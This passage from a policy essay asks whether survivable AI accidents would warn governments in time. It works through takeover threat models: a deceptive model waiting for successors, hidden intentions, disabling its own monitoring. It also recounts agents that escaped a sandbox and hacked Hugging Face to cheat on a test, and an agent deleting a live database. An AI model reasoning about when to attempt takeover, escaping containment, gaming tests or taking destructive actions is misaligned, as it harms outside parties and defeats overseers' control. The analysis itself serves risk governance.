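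Whether people get a warning from a failed takeover attempt can depend on whether models identify with their successors, even when the steps in capability are the same size. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of taking over if it tries now and a 90 per cent chance if it waits a year, but a 95 per cent chance of being replaced before then. If it cares only about its own success, it should try now, because waiting gives it only a 4.5 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.9). That attempt would fail nine times out of ten, and the failure would warn people. If the model expects its successors to share its aims and is happy for them to win instead, it should wait, and people get no warning.

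A commenter replying to Barak supposed that AI systems above capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that systems above a much higher level Y can take over. Researchers would then be able to catch and study only deceivers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The deceivers they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. The commenter still thought researchers would probably be able to study scheming AI in advance, but warned that this could easily go badly, especially if an intelligence explosion left them very little time.

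A reader of *Irretrievability* pointed out that an AI system attempting a takeover would also face a critical try, because it could not rehearse against the whole world any more than people could rehearse against it. This is a reason to expect some failed attempts. However, another commenter noted that both sides in a war face this problem and one of them often wins anyway. The AI system would only have to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponents.

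So warnings could be absent even without a sudden jump. AI systems would have to become good at hiding before they became good at winning, and they would have to be patient, probably because they expected later models to share their aims. Neither condition is far-fetched, but Collier is right that they do not justify the certainty of the book's title.

### Two rates

We can use the earlier toy model to see what happens when decisive failures are more likely. Let *w* be the average number of warning shots per year and *d* the average number of decisive failures per year, and assume the two arrive independently. In any very short period, the chance of each event is proportional to its rate, so the chance that a warning comes first is *w*/(*w* + *d*).

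Multiplying together the chances of avoiding a decisive failure in each short period of a response lasting *T* years gives e^(−*dT*). The chance that a warning comes first and the response is ready in time is therefore

*w*/(*w* + *d*) × e^(−*dT*).

The response times in the table are again roughly those after Chernobyl and Iraq.

| Warnings per year (*w*) | Decisive failures per year (*d*) | Warning comes first | Warning first, and five-month response in time | Warning first, and six-year response in time |
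|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

All the rates are invented, and an average of one decisive failure every two years is a very pessimistic assumption. But the last two rows show that more warnings do not make up for a slow response. If governments take six years to respond, ten times as many warnings raise the chance of success only from 3 to 5 per cent. Even constant warnings could not raise it above e^(−*dT*), which is still 5 per cent. Cutting the response time to five months helps far more.

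A slow response is even riskier if *d* rises as AI becomes more capable. Suppose *d* is 0.05 when the warning arrives and then doubles every year. The chance of getting through the next five months without a decisive failure is still about 98 per cent, but the chance of getting through six years falls from 74 per cent to about 1 per cent. Warnings might become more frequent too, but once governments have had one and are negotiating, further warnings help only if they speed up the negotiations.

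Deception breaks the assumption that the two rates are independent, because it can make warnings rarer and decisive failures more likely. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be clumsy, with yearly rates of *w* = 1 for warnings and *d* = 0.05 for decisive failures, or patient deceivers, with *w* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5. The chance of two years without a warning or a decisive failure is 12 per cent with clumsy systems and 30 per cent with deceivers. After two such years, the chance that the systems are deceivers has therefore risen from 50 to 71 per cent.

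Quiet years would also be normal if AI systems were safe. If safe, clumsy and deceptive systems are equally likely at the start, and safe ones cause no incidents of either kind, two quiet years raise the chance that the systems are safe from 33 to 70 per cent. The chance that they are deceptive falls to 21 per cent, and the chance that they are clumsy falls to 9 per cent. People would be right to feel somewhat safer, but most of the remaining danger would come without warning.

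Developers can also lower *w* without lowering *d*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If retraining mostly removes the visible symptoms, there will be fewer warnings but about as much danger.

### Near misses and severity scales

Institutions might not have to wait for a disaster if they can learn from near misses, events that could have done serious harm but did not. For example, a company might catch a model copying its own weights to an outside server and stop it in time. Near misses are also usually more frequent than disasters.

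How much people learn from a survivable accident depends on whether they can find its cause. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable source, a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line, and found that the cabin's pure oxygen had made it worse. Six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot yet learn in this way, because nobody understands the inside of a model as NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft. Better interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would therefore help people learn more from each near miss. It might also lead to more near misses, by letting developers catch a dangerous plan before the model carried it out.

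Researchers can also stage near misses by giving a model what looks like a chance to escape and watching what it does. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they foresee the right problems, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work on stronger systems. A model may also recognise the test. In *Irretrievability* he compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to see whether they would steal a billion, even though an intelligent thief would pay back the ten.

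Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy in which developers build and test safeguards for detecting and correcting a misaligned model, so that they don't have to get alignment right the first time. This would turn some potential disasters into near misses, but an accident can also destroy the means of correction. NASA's Viking 1 lander could accept software updates from Earth, but in November 1982 an update meant to protect its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so it could not receive another update to fix the mistake. An AI system could deliberately cause a similar problem by disabling its own monitoring.

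People also have to agree that an incident was a near miss. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people may see a warning shot where others see an easily patched bug. An agreed severity scale could settle some of these arguments in advance, as the IAEA's vocabulary for nuclear incidents does.

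The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a five-level scale for loss of control over AI. IST's researchers say in their *Q&A* (2026) that they want to help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene. At Level 3 the situation is serious and several warning signs may have appeared together, but people can still correct it. At Level 4 they may start to lose that ability. The model may be hiding what it is doing or working against safety mechanisms, and it may already have caused real harm. The boundary between these levels depends on whether people could, in theory, reverse the situation.

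A scale like this is useful because governments could attach duties to its lower levels before anyone has died. For example, a treaty might require a company to notify an international body of any Level 2 incident and to suspend the system at Level 3. IST also reports that some worrying behaviour has moved from research settings into products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch. A duty to classify such behaviour would make it harder to ignore.

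The boundary at Level 4 is less practical. A system that hides its actions well could look harmless until people try to correct it and fail, so officials might learn that it had reached Level 4 only when it was too late to act. The scale suits a loss of control that happens in stages, as IST's researchers expect, but is much less useful for an abrupt coup. The scale would probably work better with triggers that inspectors can check, such as whether a model has disabled a monitor or copied its weights elsewhere, than with a judgment about whether the situation is reversible.

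A government also can't learn from near misses inside AI companies if it never hears about them. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, at least two people in the Soviet Union worked out before 1986 how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. Their reports were classified, and officials considered a technical fix too expensive. The manuals forbade operators to let the reactor get close to those conditions, but the control room did not display the number they needed to tell how close it was. A computer in another building had to calculate it.

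## Whether a survivable accident leads to new powers

After Chernobyl, every government knew what only a few Soviet specialists had known before, and two treaties followed within five months. Other equally public accidents have changed much less. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima got the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear events, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. So even if a survivable AI accident happens before a catastrophe and everyone hears about it, governments may still do nothing useful.

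### What past warnings needed

Five conditions distinguish fairly well between the shocks that led to international agreements and those that did not. There must already be a body with technical experts and enough standing to bring rival states together. The cause has to be clear. The harm has to cross borders, so that foreign governments also have a stake. Governments' incentives have to align enough to overcome their rivalries. And somebody has to have a workable remedy ready.

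Three Mile Island did not meet the third condition. About 140,000 people left their homes, and France and the Netherlands sent observers, but very little radiation escaped and none of the harm reached another country. The United States could also fix the faults through its own regulator. The most useful result was an institute that the American nuclear industry set up in December 1979 to inspect plants and compare their performance. Operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. An accident that produces no treaty can therefore still lead to an institution that others build on after the next accident.

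The ozone case took more than a decade to meet all five conditions. Chemists proposed in 1974 that common refrigerant and aerosol gases could destroy ozone, and the industry fought regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme already had a forum for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. The Reagan administration, though usually hostile to regulation, wanted a strong treaty, and governments signed one in 1987.

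Epidemics suggest that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to how much new power institutions gain from it. SARS, a respiratory disease that countries contained within four months in 2003, led to a 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations that gave the World Health Organization more authority. After COVID-19, which did far more damage, governments spent over three years on a treaty that has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

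These conditions are a reasonable checklist but a poor way to predict outcomes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and we have only a handful of famous cases to test them against. The fourth condition is also slightly circular, since the best evidence that governments' incentives aligned is usually that they reached an agreement.

### Would an AI disaster be the right kind of warning?

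Someone who wants governments to restrain AI development, and not just sign something, needs a stricter test. The event has to be likely, and it has to happen while prevention is still possible. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected, or people will get used to it. They have to blame AI for it, though whether AI was responsible matters less. It has to turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more. A policy also has to be ready, with well-placed people arguing for it. This last criterion depends more on preparation than on the event, but the disasters people usually have in mind differ considerably in how well they meet the other seven.

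A pandemic started with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but investigators probably couldn't establish that AI was to blame. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza came from. Investigators would have to find the source and then show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus might carry no sign of AI's involvement. An AI company's records could help if the company had kept the right ones and was willing to hand them over. A pandemic would also produce little backlash against AI, because doctors would be using AI to fight it and governments would have a good excuse to build more. Governments might not act in time either, since a severe pandemic could exhaust them without slowing AI companies much.

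Military uses of AI mostly fail to prompt new powers because they arrive in stages and often in secret. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data with AI, and adding language models has made targeting about five times faster. Few people outside the armed forces have noticed. Ukraine captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and its general staff says robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. People who hear this will want their own army to have such robots. Film of armed robots confronting a crowd at home would be much more shocking, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies developing advanced AI.

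Cyberattacks on essential services are the most likely of the three, but they have to disrupt daily life to make an impression. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused queues and panic buying, and the White House got involved. A 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more technically impressive, but hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. Blaming AI for an attack should be fairly easy, because AI agents work recognisably faster than people. But AI-run attacks have been in the news since 2025, so the next one will surprise fewer people. The backlash may also be weak, because AI companies can argue that the same abilities are crucial for defence, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that attackers had used Claude.

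Backlash is the weak point in all three cases, and whether that is bad depends on one's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience over restrictions on developers, would count better cyber defences after a cyberattack as a success, but someone worried about loss of control would consider that response a failure, or at best irrelevant.

### Doubts about the world's response

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even clear warnings will prompt action. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe humanity's response to AI systems that lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests as a "collective shrug". They argue that a slightly better escape attempt won't be news because people have already heard about the last one, and that this will continue until an attempt succeeds.

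They also expect AI companies to turn a disaster to their advantage. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, the companies could say they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could say a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. The pandemic might have started with a laboratory accident, and Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance of this should have led governments to ban the riskiest work, which few researchers do and which has brought little benefit. As of August 2025, this work continued largely unrestricted, and the subject had become more partisan.

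Their other precedent suggests the opposite. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. In principle, politicians could use a minor AI accident in the same way to ban superintelligence. This weakens the resemblance condition a bit, because the lesson that governments draw from an event depends partly on which officials already have a plan, and the event need not fit that plan very well. For the same reason, a government could also draw the wrong lesson from an accident that does resemble the larger danger.

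Repeated warnings are much less likely to lead to adequate powers if each ignored warning weakens the next. Suppose the first warning has a 20 per cent chance of success. If every later warning has the same chance, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If instead people get used to warnings, so that each failure halves the next warning's chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which never falls below about 0.65. Even an endless series of warnings then has only about a 35 per cent chance of success, and more than half of that comes from the first one.

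In nuclear power, Three Mile Island made it easier to act on Chernobyl. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a first accident has a 20 per cent chance of leading to new powers and that, if it doesn't, the chance doubles to 40 per cent for the second. The chance that at least one of the two leads to new powers is then 52 per cent. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent each time, even three accidents would give only 49 per cent. This suggests that a failed warning's effect on the response to the next one can matter as much as how many more warnings there are.

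### The OpenAI incident of 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 provides a real test case. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents, without human instruction, left the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This account comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

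The first unauthorised activity that OpenAI lists was on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating in ways they should not have and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the damage and closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents escaped again, and by 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It published a full report on 26 August.

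The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed it would not count, so they kept going for days without gaining anything. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably not allowed. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

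This was an unusually good warning. Everyone survived, and nobody could doubt that AI was responsible, because the developer said so. The incident also met the resemblance condition better than any of the three imagined disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares expected early accidents to look like misuse or a simple system's blunders. In this incident, capable agents broke rules that some of them recognised, worked together without permission, and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

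Recognition went much worse. Sixty-eight days passed between the first unauthorised activity and the alert that exposed it, and Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

The Hugging Face hack was not very visceral. Nobody died, and no hospital or power station stopped working. Specialists had seen most of its elements before, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why it still made such an impression. The backlash was mixed. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for a speedy release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). By September, though, several leading developers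 were calling for a slower pace.

Judged by the five conditions from past cases, the incident looks more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert body in place | IAEA | IAEA | A UN panel that can only report |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Clear whose agents, disputed why |
| Harm across borders | None | Widespread | Little |
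| Governments' incentives aligned | Little reason to agree | Yes | No, the United States prefers self-regulation |
| Remedy ready | Mainly domestic reforms | Two sets of guidelines | Methods from other industries, but no negotiated draft |

### What governments did

The first international response came from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body appointed by the General Assembly. It released a brief on 21 September, two months after the disclosure. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, not just in a laboratory. The panel also says that stopping the agents this time does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. The brief gives no probability for a severe loss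 of control.

Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The panel diagnosed the problem quickly, but the General Assembly had told it to be "non-prescriptive". According to the panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without making recommendations. It created no new powers or commitments.

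The incident also started an argument about its cause. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about AI. They fear that talk of losing control draws attention away from ordinary legal liability, which has worked elsewhere. The panel does say that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, so the two sides differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference affects which new powers are needed. If poor oversight was the cause, courts and existing regulators can do most of what is needed, but if training gives models goals of their own, somebody has to be able to inspect how companies train them. Both can be true, and governments that want to avoid inspecting training can point to the poor oversight instead.

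On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI took part. The commitment sets out four voluntary steps, including better internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

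The safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers are voluntary, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing them (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Duball also reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

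Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start, and the institute that the nuclear industry set up in 1979 shows that a voluntary arrangement can become demanding. It did so because its members inspected one another's plants in detail and compared the results. But American nuclear operators also had a federal regulator with legal powers watching them. The AI companies have no equivalent, so a company that fell out with its auditor would have much less to fear.

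The only compulsion so far has come from older laws. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began over the summer. The commission wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later in the month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). These demands are binding, but they rest on a power that the commission already had, which covers unfair or deceptive business practices and belongs to one country. It is also unclear how much the Hugging Face incident prompted the inquiry.

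A class action against OpenAI over the break-in, which Duball also describes, similarly relies on an existing Californian law against unauthorised access to computers. Both cases mildly support having powers in advance, since officials and lawyers could use these laws without waiting for negotiations.

On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework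 within a year* (2026).

That is a fairly tentative proposal. The summit's Call to Action, according to Xinhua, mainly asks for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres asked states to begin discussions, and notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold them to the deadline.

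A week later, on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Most recently, in early December, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). Britain could pass a binding law without other countries' agreement, so putting the principles first may well delay the first binding rules.

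### Compared with Chernobyl

Governments could not respond to the incident before they knew about it, so the fairest date to count from is 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role. By 5 December, 137 days had passed, compared with the 153 days that the treaties after Chernobyl took.

| Days elapsed | After the Chernobyl explosion | After OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | IAEA's Board calls a drafting meeting | |
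| 36 | | OpenAI publishes its full report |
| 62 | | UN panel releases its brief |
| 70 | | Companies sign the voluntary accord |
| 86 | Experts begin drafting | |
| 111 | Experts from 62 states agree on two texts | |
| 125 | | Guterres calls for a framework within a year |
| 132 | | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact |
| 153 | States adopt both treaties | |

The five months are not quite over, but governments are already far behind where they were at this stage in 1986, when they had finished two texts. In 2026 nobody has called a meeting to draft one. The delay is 207 days if counted from 12 May, when the unauthorised activity began.

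If states agreed on a framework by Guterres's deadline, it would arrive sixteen months after the disclosure. With AI progressing at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those sixteen months would bring as much progress as thirty-two months at the old rate. States might then still need to ratify the framework, and somebody would have to hire inspectors.

Lack of information does not explain the gap. The Soviet Union gave its full account of Chernobyl only on 25 August 1986, ten days after the experts had agreed on both texts. The experts did not need to know exactly why the reactor exploded, because the most obvious failure was that Moscow had said nothing until Swedish workers detected the radiation. A duty to report accidents would fix that whatever had caused the explosion.

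The equivalent for AI would be a binding duty on companies to report serious incidents. In this case, its value would have depended almost entirely on which events had to be reported. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert of 19 July, so a duty triggered by that kind of alert would have brought the disclosure forward by two days at most. Under a duty to report any unauthorised internet access by an agent under test, a regulator could have known in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. That assumes the team that noticed the access would have understood that it had to report it.

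### Has growth begun?

There is a reasonable case that the incident has led to new powers. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. A UN panel that hardly anyone had heard of a year earlier produced the standard international account of the incident. The American companies have accepted outside auditors in principle, and their agreement mentions later legislation. A new Congress sits from January 2027, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in May, and Britain holds the G20 presidency all year. The guidelines that preceded the Chernobyl treaties were also non-binding, and they came five years after Three Mile Island.

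However, no international body can do anything in December 2026 that it could not do in May. The warning was about as clear as anyone could hope for, because the company confessed and independent experts explained the danger to the UN while world leaders were in New York. If that does not lead to new powers, it is hard to see what further information would help.

The second reading better describes the situation so far. The first is mainly a forecast, and a reasonable one, but most of the evidence for it concerns attention, which tends to fade. A binding duty to report incidents would be a good early sign that the first reading is right, because it would place little burden on governments and both Guterres and Burnham have asked for more disclosure. If states cannot agree on even that duty in 2027, they are unlikely to accept inspections.

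The incident is a limited test because it did so little harm. It shows that a clear but almost harmless warning led to little new authority within a few months. A worse accident might lead to much more. Perhaps governments give up some of their freedom only when voters fear for their own safety, as many did after Chernobyl. But if the events of 2026 were AI's Three Mile Island, the strategy of starting small and growing now depends on a second accident that is more damaging but still survivable.

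## Which AI risks allow gradual strengthening and which do not

How likely such an accident is, and how much it would help, depends on the kind of AI risk. A long power cut can embarrass a government into acting and leave it able to do so, while a successful coup removes the people who would have responded. Sorting the risks requires working out how each would happen, what people would probably see first, and whether that first event would meet the conditions of survival, recognition, time and resemblance.

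The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sets out a similar scheme in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It recommends rapid containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, long-term monitoring and early adjustment for harms that accumulate, and safeguards before deployment for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. The scheme leaves out military AI and doesn't address whether governments would learn the right lesson from an early accident.

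### Cyberattacks and cascading failures

An attacker can use AI to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and try thousands of targets at once. The damage depends largely on how the targets are connected. When a power line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and fail too. In financial markets, one program's selling lowers prices and prompts other programs to sell. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a cascade specific to AI, in which one system's error becomes another's input and grows as it passes from system to system.

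Suppose each failure causes *m* further failures on average. If *m* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) failures, including the first. That is 2 failures when *m* is 0.5 and 10 when *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the average total has no limit, and a cascade may continue until little is left that can fail.

Past cascades have stopped well short of that, and regulators have learned from them. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Five weeks later the financial regulator approved automatic trading halts for individual shares. In August 2003 a software fault hid alarms from grid operators in Ohio, and the blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. American grid reliability standards were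 voluntary at the time. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make them compulsory, and the compulsory standards took effect in 2007. This slow, four-year response was tolerable because both countries would have survived another blackout in the meantime.

Governments can also improvise more in this area than in most others. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis and rates 13 of them against a library of scenarios. By these ratings, existing institutions could carry out several of the 13 at short notice in a cyber or biological crisis, but are much less ready for a loss of control or a seizure of power. The ratings are provisional because they were made by the research team itself, at most twice per item.

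Strengthening institutions gradually is therefore probably enough for cyberattacks and cascades. Governments can learn from one cyberattack about the next, even if they don't learn about AI systems with aims of their own. This conclusion would change if *m* came close to 1 across several essential services at once.

### Accidents with autonomous agents

An AI agent can do harm without an attacker or hidden aim if it has permission to change something important, acts on a misunderstanding, and finishes before anyone intervenes. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes. According to the World Internet Conference, the platform responded by quickly separating the databases programmers experiment on from those customers use.

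Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, expects such accidents to become a normal part of life. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and have little slack between them. Nobody can foresee every combination of small faults, and a tightly connected system leaves little time to work out what is happening. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that were already complicated and tightly connected.

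Inevitable accidents hurt companies but can help institutions that learn by trial and error. Jackson cites scenarios costing from millions to billions of dollars, all well below a national catastrophe. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) mentions a possible reply to people who treat AI catastrophe as final, which is that most AI failures today are observable and recur. An agency could investigate dozens of these failures a year, as air accident investigators do with crashes.

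Institutions might hear about few of these incidents, though. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. And although the total harm could be very large, there may be no single accident bad enough to make governments act.

A bigger worry is that many agents could fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error each day. If the errors are independent, there is about one accident a day, and practically never more than ten. If all the companies use the same model and every error comes from a faulty update, they go 1,000 days on average without an accident, and then all have one at once. The average number of accidents is the same in both cases, but only the first gives people frequent small accidents to learn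 from.

### AI-assisted pandemics

Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain or make a suitable pathogen, produce it and release it, and people with bad intentions and little training have failed at each stage. AI could supply some of the missing expertise by explaining technical material and helping to solve problems. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the same scientific report, states that the actual increase in risk is uncertain because an attacker still faces practical barriers to producing a weapon.

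The formula for cascading failures also works for diseases if *m* is the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose an attack infects 100 people. If *m* is 0.8, the outbreak dies out after about 500 infections. If *m* is 2 and each round of infection takes five days, new infections reach a billion per round after about 116 days, ignoring immunity and people's efforts to avoid one another. That is less time than the 153 days governments took to adopt the treaties after Chernobyl.

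So one property of the pathogen can move the same crime from one class of risk to another. After a contained outbreak, nearly everyone survives and governments have time to respond, though they might not recognise what happened. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992. It might be even harder to prove that AI helped an attacker. But governments could act without that proof, because checking who orders synthetic DNA makes sense whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. Gradual strengthening is therefore probably enough for contained outbreaks.

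An engineered pandemic might involve a deadlier pathogen that spreads easily and appears in several cities at once, but it would probably not kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people are spread out and live in different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere. Institutions might therefore survive and learn, but perhaps only after hundreds of millions of deaths. The knowledge behind the attack would also still exist, so another attacker could use it before governments finished a treaty.

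Governments can also learn the wrong lesson from past outbreaks. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. The case for governments having powers in place before an engineered pandemic is therefore strong, though it rests more on how many people could die than on governments being unable to learn from outbreaks. It would be much weaker if studies showed that a lack of laboratory skills still stops nearly everyone who has AI's help from making a pandemic pathogen.

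### Takeover by a misaligned system

Kasirzadeh traces the usual account of an AI takeover to two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very capable system would not necessarily share people's goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

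An intelligence explosion would give a misaligned system unusual opportunities, because AI systems would be doing most of the developer's research and might be monitoring one another. The system could pass its aims on to its successors and use the developer's computers to become more capable. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which more computing power makes the system better at obtaining still more, while people become less able to intervene. This loop would not necessarily have a limit comparable to the shortage of prey that checks a growing predator population.

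*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that every step in a catastrophe scenario needs its own evidence. The initial failure has to have large effects in the world, those effects have to spread, people have to fail to stop them, and recovery has to fail as well. This is a good standard, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can understate the risk. If five safeguards each have an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 3 per cent. If all five depend on whether the AI system is much more capable than the people guarding it, the chance could be 50 per cent.

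A successful takeover fails the survival condition by definition. During an intelligence explosion, institutions may have too little time to respond, and a system that hides its aims may keep them from recognizing the danger. Christiano and Barak expect clumsier systems to fail first and provide a warning, but this is disputed.

Even with a warning, adding capabilities one at a time might help less than it seems. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues judged that some loss-of-control scenarios require up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of them. A single gap could therefore make the response fail, and an institution with half of them might have almost no protection. Even if an institution had all 12 and each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would all work at once only 28 per cent of the time. The researchers judged far fewer capabilities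 indispensable in biological scenarios, so each new one would be worth something on its own there.

Institutions therefore need the powers to stop an AI from seizing control before one tries. Expanding their powers in response might be enough if they could do it very quickly, if progress did not accelerate after AI took over AI research, and if several weak systems tried to seize control and failed.

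### Seizure of power by a small group

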